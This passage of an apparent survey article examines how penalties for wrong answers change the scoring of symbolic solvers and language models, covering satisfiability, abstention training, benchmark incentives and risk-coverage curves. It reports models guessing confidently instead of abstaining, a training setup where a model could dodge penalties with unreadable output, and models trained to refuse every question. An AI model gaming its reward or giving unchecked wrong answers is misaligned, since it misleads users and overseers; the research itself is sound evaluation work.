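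No penalty can put a language model ahead of MiniSAT here, because MiniSAT settled every formula and its answers define what counts as correct. Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, so even a simple program could try them all. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is more useful for showing how differently an evaluator has to treat answers of "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable".

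A program can check a model's assignment by substituting the values into every clause, so a wrong assignment can be treated as a non-answer, as in integration and planning. This check doesn't work when the model reports that there is no solution, because there are no values to substitute. Hazra and colleagues show a satisfiable formula that both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o called unsatisfiable, and a user who trusted them would have stopped looking for a solution.

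A model can also guess "unsatisfiable" from the number of clauses. A random assignment satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has an average of

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

solutions. With ten variables and 110 clauses, the average is about 0.0004, so fewer than one such formula in 2,000 has a solution. Reporting "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula is then right more than 99.9% of the time, which is enough to earn points even at λ = 999. A penalty discourages this guess only if the evaluator includes enough satisfiable formulas that look similar.

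In the middle of the hard region, where half of the formulas have a solution, a program that always reported "unsatisfiable" would get about 50% right. Most of the language models did much worse, so they must often have returned assignments that did not work. A checker would catch all of those errors. Accuracy alone therefore understates how safe such a model would be with a checker and overstates the value of the program that always reports "unsatisfiable".

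A model that searches for an assignment, finds none and reports "unsatisfiable" is making a guess too. How good the guess is depends on how often the search succeeds when a solution exists. Suppose half of the formulas have solutions, and the model finds one for a share s of those. When it finds none, the probability that the formula is unsatisfiable is

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5(1 − s)) = 1/(2 − s).

At λ = 16, the break-even confidence is 16/17, or about 94%. After a failed search, the probability that "unsatisfiable" is correct exceeds this only if s, the fraction of satisfiable formulas for which the model finds solutions, is above 15/16. A model that finds solutions for 90% of them should therefore report "unknown" when its search fails, because "unsatisfiable" would be right only 91% of the time.

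Hazra and colleagues tested both a decision version, which asks only whether a solution exists, and a search version, which also asks for the assignment. DeepSeek-R1 identified satisfiable formulas accurately but often could not find an assignment in the hard region. The decision version gives full credit for such an answer, while the search version gives none. This resembles the cases where GPT-5 correctly answered "does not terminate" but its witness failed.

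### When the penalty matters

In all three domains, as in termination, one kind of answer comes with evidence that is usually quick to check, while the opposite answer is a claim about every possibility.

| Domain | Answer with a cheap check | How a program checks it | Answer without a cheap check in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | A formula for the integral | Differentiates it | No elementary integral exists |
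| Planning | A plan | Simulates each action | No plan exists |
| Satisfiability | An assignment | Substitutes the values | The formula is unsatisfiable |
| Termination | A cycle that can repeat for ever | Follows the cycle | The program always halts |

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer hardly matters to a user who can run a quick check on the answer and does so. If there is no quick check, the penalty can determine whether a learned solver should answer at all and which solver ranks first. Benchmarks in integration and planning have mostly avoided this problem by using tasks that have a solution and giving credit only for finding it.

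Several results do not fit this pattern. Mathematica solves more second-order differential equations than the network does with one candidate per equation, so it scores higher at every penalty for wrong answers, whether or not anyone checks the network's candidates. When a formula is small, a program can check even an answer of "unsatisfiable" by trying every assignment, so the difficulty of checking depends on the size of the task as well as the kind of answer.

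Symbolic systems also give wrong answers. Shalyt and colleagues found that WolframAlpha gave a wrong value for a limit after they added three symbols to the problem. Someone who checks only the language model's answers would miss that error.

A learned system can also avoid wrong answers without a check on its output. Barket and colleagues train networks to choose which of Maple's 13 integration methods to run, and Maple then does the integration. They argue that even a network with 99% accuracy could not replace a computer algebra algorithm if users insist on exact results. Their networks choose the method with the simplest result nearly 90% of the time. A poor choice can lengthen the wait or complicate the formula, but it doesn't make the integral wrong.

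## Do language models abstain when errors are penalised?

When an answer can't be checked quickly, a solver can avoid being wrong only by declining to answer. Developers of verifiers know SV-COMP's penalties in advance and can decide which shortcuts to include. Language models have usually been trained with rewards for right answers, and evaluators often score them under a rule that the prompt doesn't mention. In the termination tests by Sultan and colleagues, the prompt warned of penalties without giving the point values, and the strongest models hardly ever abstained. Adding the values to the prompt should fix this if the models lacked only that information, but it may not help much if training has made answering a habit.

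### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on the benchmarks developers use to choose between models. Most of these count only right answers, so they favour models that guess. A separate test that penalises errors can do little to discourage guessing while the main benchmarks reward it.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveyed ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the multiple-choice science exam GPQA, the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. On that scale, "I don't know" may still get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

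Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose stating a confidence target and the matching penalty with each question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of their paper, gives the correct penalty of 3 for a 75% target. They want these instructions added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because new hallucination tests rarely reach the leaderboards. An evaluator can then compare right and wrong answers across several targets to see whether a model adapts, without asking it for a probability.

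The 2026 version also lists drawbacks. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a benchmark that always states one is unlike ordinary use. A hidden penalty, unlike a stated one, could test whether a model works out that a mistake about a lift's capacity matters more than a mistake about an acronym. The scoring also has only three outcomes, none of which fits a hedged answer such as "I would guess". The first drawback hardly applies to solver competitions, which publish their rules.

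### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four models, using the factual questions in SimpleQA. They first asked the questions with no scoring rule, then added a rule equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points per error. They also tested a consistency check, a smaller version of the voting in the termination tests, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows points per 100 questions when each error loses one point.

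| Model | No rule stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule raised every score by 3 to 20 points, so the models had lacked information. Claude Opus 4.5 came second when no rule was stated, because it declined about a third of the questions by default, but it came last once all four models were told the rule. Scores under a penalty that the prompt doesn't mention therefore partly measure how cautious each developer has made its model.

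The models abstained more as the confidence target rose, with one exception, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right, although the prompt had made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

A prompt can also make a model that often abstains answer almost every question. In a further test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions when the prompt stated no rule, and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When the prompt told it to guess, it declined only 1.5%, and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. That added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without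 the instruction, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, report a much weaker response to penalties. They gave 11 models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, with a stated penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

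The two experiments used different models, questions and wording, so it is unclear why their results disagree. Models may be more likely to abstain when they can't recall a fact than when they can work out an answer, even a faulty one. Termination problems are closer to the mathematics questions in this respect, which would fit the low abstention rates that Sultan and colleagues saw.

A good test of abstention includes scoring rules under which a model should never abstain, because more abstention isn't always better. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with four options. Under two of its four scoring rules, a right answer earns 4 or 8 points and a wrong one loses 1. If refusing scores zero, answering breaks even at 20% or 11% confidence. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so refusing always scores worse on average than guessing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful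 to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also asks the model to state its confidence under each penalty. An evaluator can then distinguish a model that misjudges its chances from one that judges them well but answers when it should abstain.

### Amplifying abstention inside the model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, intervened in models' internal computation instead of changing the prompt. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable questions and questions with no supported answer, such as one about a passage that lacks the relevant fact. In each model, they found a small group of components, typically about 5% of the total, that influence whether the reply begins as an answer or as an abstention. The components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that push towards abstaining, which are often too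 weak to reverse the decision.

The researchers multiplied the output of selected components by a factor α. At α = 1 the model is unchanged, and at α = 3 those components contribute three times as much. This α is not a penalty for wrong answers. The model receives no scoring rule, and no formula converts α into λ.

| Components amplified, with α up to 3 | Unanswerable questions that the model answered | Answerable questions that it declined |
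|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Those that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Amplifying the abstaining components more strongly, by raising α, reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other by a similar amount, much as moving a confidence threshold would. Even at α = 1,000, the models still answered unanswerable questions.

A small classifier using the activity of the same components decided correctly whether to answer 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own preferences did. It declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. The models therefore contain information about answerability that they don't fully use by default. But Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. A wrong termination verdict is such an error, because every program either always halts or doesn't.

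### Training with penalties

Developers can also build the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning on tasks with known answers, a model generates several replies to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Several teams have instead used +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. According to He and colleagues, the TruthRL method uses this scoring with λ = 1.

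Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and train a separate model for each penalty. They first used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. With λ = 0 in training, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong. With λ = 1, it got 77.5% right and fewer than 2% wrong. The penalty removed at least 14 errors per 100 puzzles but also about six right answers, which improves the total score if the scoring deducts more than about 0.45 points per error.

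The model also learned to abstain mainly on hard puzzles when the penalty λ was 1 to 5, declining 60–95% of them and 5–10% of the easy ones. With λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles for a time before dropping back to 10%. With λ = 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The table below gives results per 100 problems, with scores calculated from the published rates.

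| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 77 | −94 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | about 6 | 81 | −12 |
| 10 | about 63 | 2.75 | 34.4 | 60 | +19 |

A training penalty of 1 removed about five errors per 100 problems and lost only one right answer. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors but lost about 25 right answers, so the model trained with the higher penalty scores better only if an error loses more than about seven points. These figures may be slightly too favourable, because the researchers used the same validation problems to choose which version of each model to report.

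A developer also has to decide how much to penalise a malformed reply during training. Mohamadi and colleagues deducted half as much for a malformed reply as for a wrong answer. With no deduction, a model could learn to avoid penalties by writing unreadable output instead of "I don't know".

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) scored right answers +1 and wrong answers −1, and varied the score r for abstaining. The break-even confidence is then (1 + r)/2, and the equivalent penalty ratio is (1 + r)/(1 − r). They trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages right, wrong and declined.

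| Score for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Break-even confidence | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

In the first row, both models answer every question, which is the best policy because a blind guess among four options already reaches the 25% threshold. Granite abstains too often in the last row, where it declines every question. In the row above, 15 of its 21 answers were right, or about 71%, so the same answers would still have earned points at a 65% threshold.

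Jha and colleagues tested Qwen with an "I don't know" option. Before training, it got 65% of questions right and 27% wrong. Training it with a score of zero for abstaining left errors at 27% and reduced right answers by about ten percentage points. Training it with a score of 0.3 for abstaining reduced both errors and right answers by 17 percentage points, which improves the overall result only if the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than roughly the credit for a right one. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance.

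On open-ended mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone failed to teach Granite to abstain. The untrained model said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, so training had almost no abstentions to reward. The trained model got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never declined to answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning, using examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". That version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. Comparing it with the untrained model, they describe a large drop in errors for a modest loss of accuracy. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, it gave 31 fewer right answers and eight fewer wrong ones per 100 problems, so it scores higher only if the penalty for an error is about four points or more.

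### One model for any target

A model trained with one penalty suits only one threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on a range of penalties, stating the current one in the prompt. It abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but the response was weak. Wu and colleagues had tried something similar and saw no visible response.

He and colleagues trace that failure to a step in GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO scores a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are "I don't know", scoring 0, and half are wrong, scoring −λ. At λ = 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted scores are +1 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers. At λ = 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted scores are the same. The size of the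 penalty affects the adjusted scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups were rare.

Their own method, RLEC, leaves out the division. The penalty at a 90% target is 81 times the penalty at a 10% target, so without the division it can dominate training. RLEC therefore starts with the full penalties and gradually moves to the rescaled points, 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, which have the same break-even confidence.

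He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the accuracy target stated in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. The share of given answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points below the higher target. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from roughly 55 to 41 and wrong answers from roughly 26 to 10.

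A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, met its accuracy targets almost exactly across all the questions pooled together, but fell far short on factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the accuracy of its answers averaged 37 percentage points below target. The ten targets, from 0% to 90%, average 45%, so only about 9% of its answers can have been right. After training, the model declined more of these questions but was no better at picking out the few it could answer.

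Results were better on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest. He et al. tested accuracy targets up to 95%, a range that includes SV-COMP's threshold of 94.1%, although training had used targets only up to 90%. As the target rose, the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones, and the accuracy of the answers given generally met the target.

An alternative is to train a model to output its confidence and have a separate program withhold answers whose confidence is below the threshold. He and colleagues compared RLEC with a method of this type, using an average score over all ten targets. The confidence method did slightly better with the smaller model (0.235 to 0.214), and RLEC did better with the larger one (0.261 to 0.236). But the confidence method produced only multiples of 10%, so a threshold of 94.1% would accept only answers with 100% confidence, as would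 any other threshold between 90% and 100%.

### Current models on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so λ is 1. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that this index reflects a model's usefulness better than accuracy does. In the first results, the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero.

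The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 10/40, or 25%, and an index of 50.

Applying both measures to the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues, with no rule stated, shows how much the order can change.

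| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | about 97% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | about 86% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | about 92% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | about 48% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 21% | 97% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 25% | −5 |

Subtracting wrong answers from right ones moves Claude Opus 4.5 from fourth by accuracy to second, and moves GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. Gemini 3 Pro leads on both measures despite having one of the two highest hallucination rates. It guessed on nearly every question it couldn't answer, but there were relatively few of them. The hallucination rate alone therefore isn't enough to rank models.

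For the autumn 2026 models, Artificial Analysis gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The first two models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h, both written as fractions, the score per question is

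a − λh(1 − a).

The table uses this formula to show how accurate each model must be to reach a given score.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy needed for an index of 0 | Accuracy needed for an index of 30 | Accuracy needed to break even at λ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 37% | 56% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 33% | 53% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 10% | 37% | 64% |
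| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 4% | 33% | 39% |

With an index of 30, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra would tie with Gemini 4 Argon despite answering 23 percentage points more of the questions correctly. If that lead were smaller, Astra would still rank first by accuracy, but Argon would rank first by index.

The range from 4% to 59% also shows that not all leading models still guess often. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that responded least to stated penalties in the tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, while Gemini 4 Argon declined nearly all the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer correctly. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement. A model that declines obscure factual questions may also still guess about whether a program halts.

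## How should an evaluator choose the penalty?

An evaluator who knows how people will use a solver's answers can work out the penalty from costs. Suppose each task costs the user C_right if the solver answers correctly, C_none if it gives no usable answer and the user falls back on another method, and C_wrong if the user acts on a wrong answer. Compared with a non-answer, a correct answer saves C_none − C_right, and a wrong one adds C_wrong − C_none. The penalty ratio is the added cost divided by the saving:

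λ = (C_wrong − C_none)/(C_none − C_right).

Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, derive the same ratio. They show that if costs add up from task to task, nothing else about how the solvers are used affects their ranking.

### A reviewed suggestion and an unreviewed proof

An engineer asks a language model whether a loop terminates and why. Without a suggestion, the analysis takes her 60 minutes. Reviewing a suggestion takes 10 minutes, and if it is wrong she rejects it and does the full analysis anyway. A correct answer therefore takes her 10 minutes, no answer takes 60 and a wrong answer takes 70, so λ = (70 − 60)/(60 − 10) = 0.2. Reviewing a suggestion saves her time on average if it is more than 17% likely to be right.

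Another team ships a program as soon as a solver reports that the program always halts. If the solver gives no verdict, a specialist analyses the program for $2,000. A false proof costs the team $100,000 on average, after allowing for the chance that ordinary testing catches the fault first. A correct proof costs nothing, so λ = (100,000 − 2,000)/2,000 = 49.

| Use | Right | No answer | Wrong | λ | Break-even confidence |
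|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion, reviewer catches every error | 10 min | 60 min | 70 min | 0.2 | 17% |
| Suggestion, reviewer misses 5% of errors | 10 min | 60 min | 187 min | 2.5 | 72% |
| Unreviewed proof | $0 | $2,000 | $100,000 | 49 | 98% |
| Unreviewed proof, expensive specialist | $0 | $20,000 | $100,000 | 4 | 80% |

In the second row, each missed error leads to 40 hours of repairs. In the earlier worked example, the learned solver got 900 right and 60 wrong, and the symbolic solver got 780 right and none wrong, so they tie at λ = 2. The learned solver is therefore the better choice in the first row and the symbolic solver in the other three.

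The last row has a lower penalty because the alternative to the solver is more expensive. If the specialist sometimes passes a faulty program, the expected cost of her mistakes adds to the cost of a non-answer and lowers λ further. False alarms and false proofs differ in cost, so an evaluator may need a separate ratio for each.

The hardest cost to estimate is usually that of a wrong answer. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, work through the case of medical diagnosis. They assume a malpractice payment of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two thirds of lawsuits, and an error in one diagnosis out of 100. The expected payment per error is then

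$500,000 × (2/3) × (1/100,000)/(1/100) ≈ $333.

The paper introduces the estimate as "about $1,000", but its own calculation gives $333. If a non-answer sends the patient to a doctor who charges $50, λ is 5.7 at $333 and 19 at $1,000. Both dollar estimates are probably too low, since they leave out the harm to patients who never sue.

It can be easier to ask people for their threshold and calculate the ratio from that. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an engineer who would rely on a proof only above 98% confidence is using λ = 49. Another option is to survey users, as *How do you feel?* (2023) does to measure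 how much they value correct, wrong and rejected decisions in hate-speech detection. The best model by those values is not the most accurate one.

### Large penalties make scores noisier

A solver might get 90% of 2,000 tasks right and 1% wrong, and leave the rest unanswered. If the tasks are a random sample, the number of wrong answers will vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.4. At λ = 16, that is about 71 points in the score. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 13 points. The 20 errors therefore add much more noise to the score than the 1,800 correct answers do.

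| Penalty ratio λ | Expected score | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 13 |
| 1 | 1,780 | 15 |
| 4 | 1,720 | 25 |
| 16 | 1,480 | 76 |
| 99 | −180 | 445 |

At λ = 16, an evaluator would need about 32 times as many tasks to measure this solver's score per task as precisely as its accuracy. If two such solvers fail on unrelated tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 108 points, so a lead of 200 could easily be chance.

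When both solvers run on the same tasks, the evaluator can reduce the noise by comparing them task by task, since tasks on which they score the same add nothing to the difference. A simple way to do this is to resample the tasks many times, with replacement, and rescore both solvers on each sample. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses 2,000 such samples, the same ones for every language model it compares.

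Errors that share a cause add even more noise. If the 20 errors come from four bugs that cause five wrong answers each, the standard deviation rises to about ten errors, or 160 points at λ = 16. The evaluator should then resample whole families of similar programs instead of single tasks.

Sound solvers make too few errors for an evaluator to estimate their error rate. *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (2022) compares six verification algorithms on 6,024 tasks, and none of them gave more than three wrong answers. One of them, IMC, produced 1,871 correct proofs and no wrong ones. When n answers contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the limit for IMC's proofs is about 0.16%. That is low enough for a user whose break-even confidence is 98%, but a user who requires 99.9% would need about 3,000 proofs without an error.

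Significance tests also need a rule for non-answers. Narizzano and colleagues tested whether the speed differences between eight solvers could be due to chance. A paired test that counted each failure as the full time limit found nine significant differences that an unpaired test excluding failed runs did not, while the unpaired test found one that the paired test did not.

### Wrong labels cost more than noise

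Suppose a program always halts but the benchmark lists it as non-terminating. A solver that correctly answers "true" loses 32 SV-COMP points instead of gaining 2, a difference of 34. If one of two otherwise equal solvers proves that three such programs halt and the other times out on them, the better solver trails by 96 points when it should lead by 6. If a faulty program is instead listed as correct, a solver that finds the fault loses 16 points instead of gaining 1.

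If a share e of the labels is wrong, a solver that is always right scores an average of

1 − (1 + λ)e

per answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an average error rate of 6.49% in the questions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. If every one of those errors turned a right answer into a wrong one, a perfect solver would score −0.10 per question at λ = 16, which is worse than never answering. Wrong labels can cost a solver points only on tasks it answers, so they favour solvers with low coverage.

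*A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026), which covers programs for industrial controllers, calls a mislabelled task "the most damaging defect a suite can have". Some labels come from faults the researchers inserted on purpose, some from expert inspection, and some from agreement between tools followed by a manual audit. The paper marks 19 tasks as candidates because no tool has yet confirmed their labels, and bases its conclusions on the other 31.

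Auditing 2,000 labels by hand may be impractical, but an evaluator can check the labels for the 20 answers that lost points. At a high penalty, those labels affect the scores most. The evaluator has to check every solver's errors to the same standard, and will still miss wrong labels that a solver happened to match.

### Objections to penalties

Any particular penalty can look arbitrary. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that hand difficult cases to people, notes that the cost of a rejection has to be set in advance, which isn't always possible. *Benchmarking of Java Verification Tools at the Software Verification Competition (SV-COMP)* (2018) explains that the competition penalizes errors heavily to favour correctness. That is a reason for a large penalty, but not for choosing 16 over 10 or 25.

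Accuracy sets λ = 0, so an evaluator who reports only accuracy has still chosen a penalty. Counting only the share of questions answered wrongly is the opposite extreme and gives an abstention the same value as a right answer, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. An evaluator who doesn't know how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention can report how the solvers rank over a range of penalties.

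A heavy penalty can also let a few errors outweigh many correct answers. Without category weights, a solver can score at most 3,855 points on the termination tasks used by Sultan and colleagues, but would score −50,064 if it got them all wrong. At λ = 16, a solver with 1,800 right answers and 100 wrong ones scores 200 points and ranks below a solver with 300 right and none wrong. That order is correct for a team that ships software based on unreviewed proofs, but wrong for an engineer who reviews every suggestion, because λ = 16 is too heavy a penalty for her use.

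The objection is stronger when the 100 errors share a cause, because fixing one bug might remove them all. The formula for λ assumes that every error adds the same amount of harm. Casati and colleagues note that frequent errors can also do more harm than the formula assumes, for example if customers lose trust.

Some critics worry about rewarding a tool that answers only easy tasks. The extreme case is a tool that never answers, which would beat all eight language models in the SimpleQA results at λ = 9. Ravikumar rescored the same results and found that this tool also wins at λ = 1 and λ = 2. As λ rises from 1 to 2, o1-preview falls from first to fifth among the models, and Claude 3 Sonnet rises from fourth to first.

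Ravikumar accepts that such a ranking is correct for a user who weighs wrong answers and non-answers that way, but useless as a measure of capability. Evaluators can fix this by reporting coverage next to the score, preferably broken down by difficulty, and by including a program that never answers as a baseline. On SimpleQA, o1-preview beats that baseline only when the penalty is below 0.89.

The drawback of a mild penalty is that it can tempt developers to gamble for first place. Suppose a developer trails the leader by 10 points, and her solver could guess on 50 unsettled tasks with an independent 60% chance of being right on each. At λ = 1, she has a 45% chance of overtaking the leader. At λ = 16, she would need at least 48 correct guesses, which has a probability of about one in 200 million.

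But a heavy penalty doesn't prevent every gamble. If all 50 verdicts depend on a single assumption that is 60% likely to hold, she has a 60% chance of winning at either penalty. Organisers can discourage such gambles by declaring a tie when the lead is small enough to be due to chance.

### Publishing counts and plotting the score

If an evaluator publishes the numbers of correct, wrong and unanswered tasks, readers can apply their own penalties. They can also plot each solver's score per task against λ. For a fixed set of answers, the plot is a straight line that starts at the solver's accuracy and falls by its error rate for each unit of λ. In the worked example, the learned solver's line starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.06 per unit, the symbolic solver's line stays level at 0.78, and the two cross at the tying penalty.

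Casati and colleagues call this plot a value operating characteristic curve. If one solver's curve is never below another's, that solver is at least as good for every user. If a solver can adjust its abstentions to the penalty, its score follows the highest of several lines at each penalty. In the worked example, this adjustment keeps the learned solver ahead up to λ = 7 instead of λ = 2.

An evaluator should not assume that a language model will make this adjustment when the prompt states a different penalty. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The prompt's wording affected abstention far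 more than the penalty did, so a report should give both.

Medical researchers have long used a similar plot, the decision curve, with the user's threshold on the horizontal axis. Vickers and colleagues drew one for a model that predicts prostate cancer, using data from 740 men. They judged that most men's thresholds for a biopsy lie between 10% and 40%, and in that range using the model was better than giving a biopsy to everyone or to no one. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but sets in advance a range of 5% to 30% for interpretation. Setting the range in advance stops researchers from choosing the one where their model looks best.

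### Risk-coverage curves

If a solver attaches a confidence to each answer, an evaluator can also measure how well it recognizes its own errors. The evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident and accepts only those above a threshold. The selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of risk against coverage. With a threshold t, the rescaled score from earlier, which gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, can be read off any point on the curve. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes it as

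coverage × (1 − risk − t).

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes it as a popular summary. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that it gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. With N answers, an error in position k of the ranking adds

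(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N)/N

to the AURC. Suppose solver A gives 100 answers and its only error is the one it was most confident about. Solver B makes eight errors, in positions 50 to 57. A's AURC is 0.0519 and B's is 0.0513, so B comes out slightly ahead despite making eight times as many errors.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of tasks instead of the number of accepted answers. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, is the average rate of undetected errors. An error in position k now adds (N − k + 1)/N², so A scores 0.010 and B scores 0.038. In tests of 13 confidence measures for image classifiers, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. In one dataset, many of the most confident errors were on images with ambiguous or wrong labels, so AURC may also amplify labelling mistakes.

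Neither area can replace a penalty, because both average over levels of coverage that a given user might never choose, and both need a confidence score for every answer. Most symbolic tools don't provide one, so they appear on the plot as a single point. Many language models do too, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes in a comparison on legal questions. An evaluator can get a rough confidence score for a language model by asking it for one, or by repeating the question and counting how many replies agree.

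An evaluator can still compare a single point with a curve. Zhang and colleagues adjust the threshold until both systems have the same coverage and then compare their error rates. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so the published figures aren't enough to determine which model is better at abstaining.

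The evaluator can also fix the error rate and compare coverage, which suits users with a firm limit on errors. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does this for software that identifies molecules. In the worked example, the learned solver that withholds 100 answers is wrong on 1.2% of those it gives. At that limit, it covers 86% of tasks and the symbolic solver covers 78%. Matching the error rate of a symbolic solver that makes no errors is unreliable, because the learned solver's coverage would then depend on where its most confident error falls in its confidence ranking. In either comparison, the evaluator should set the threshold on separate tasks.

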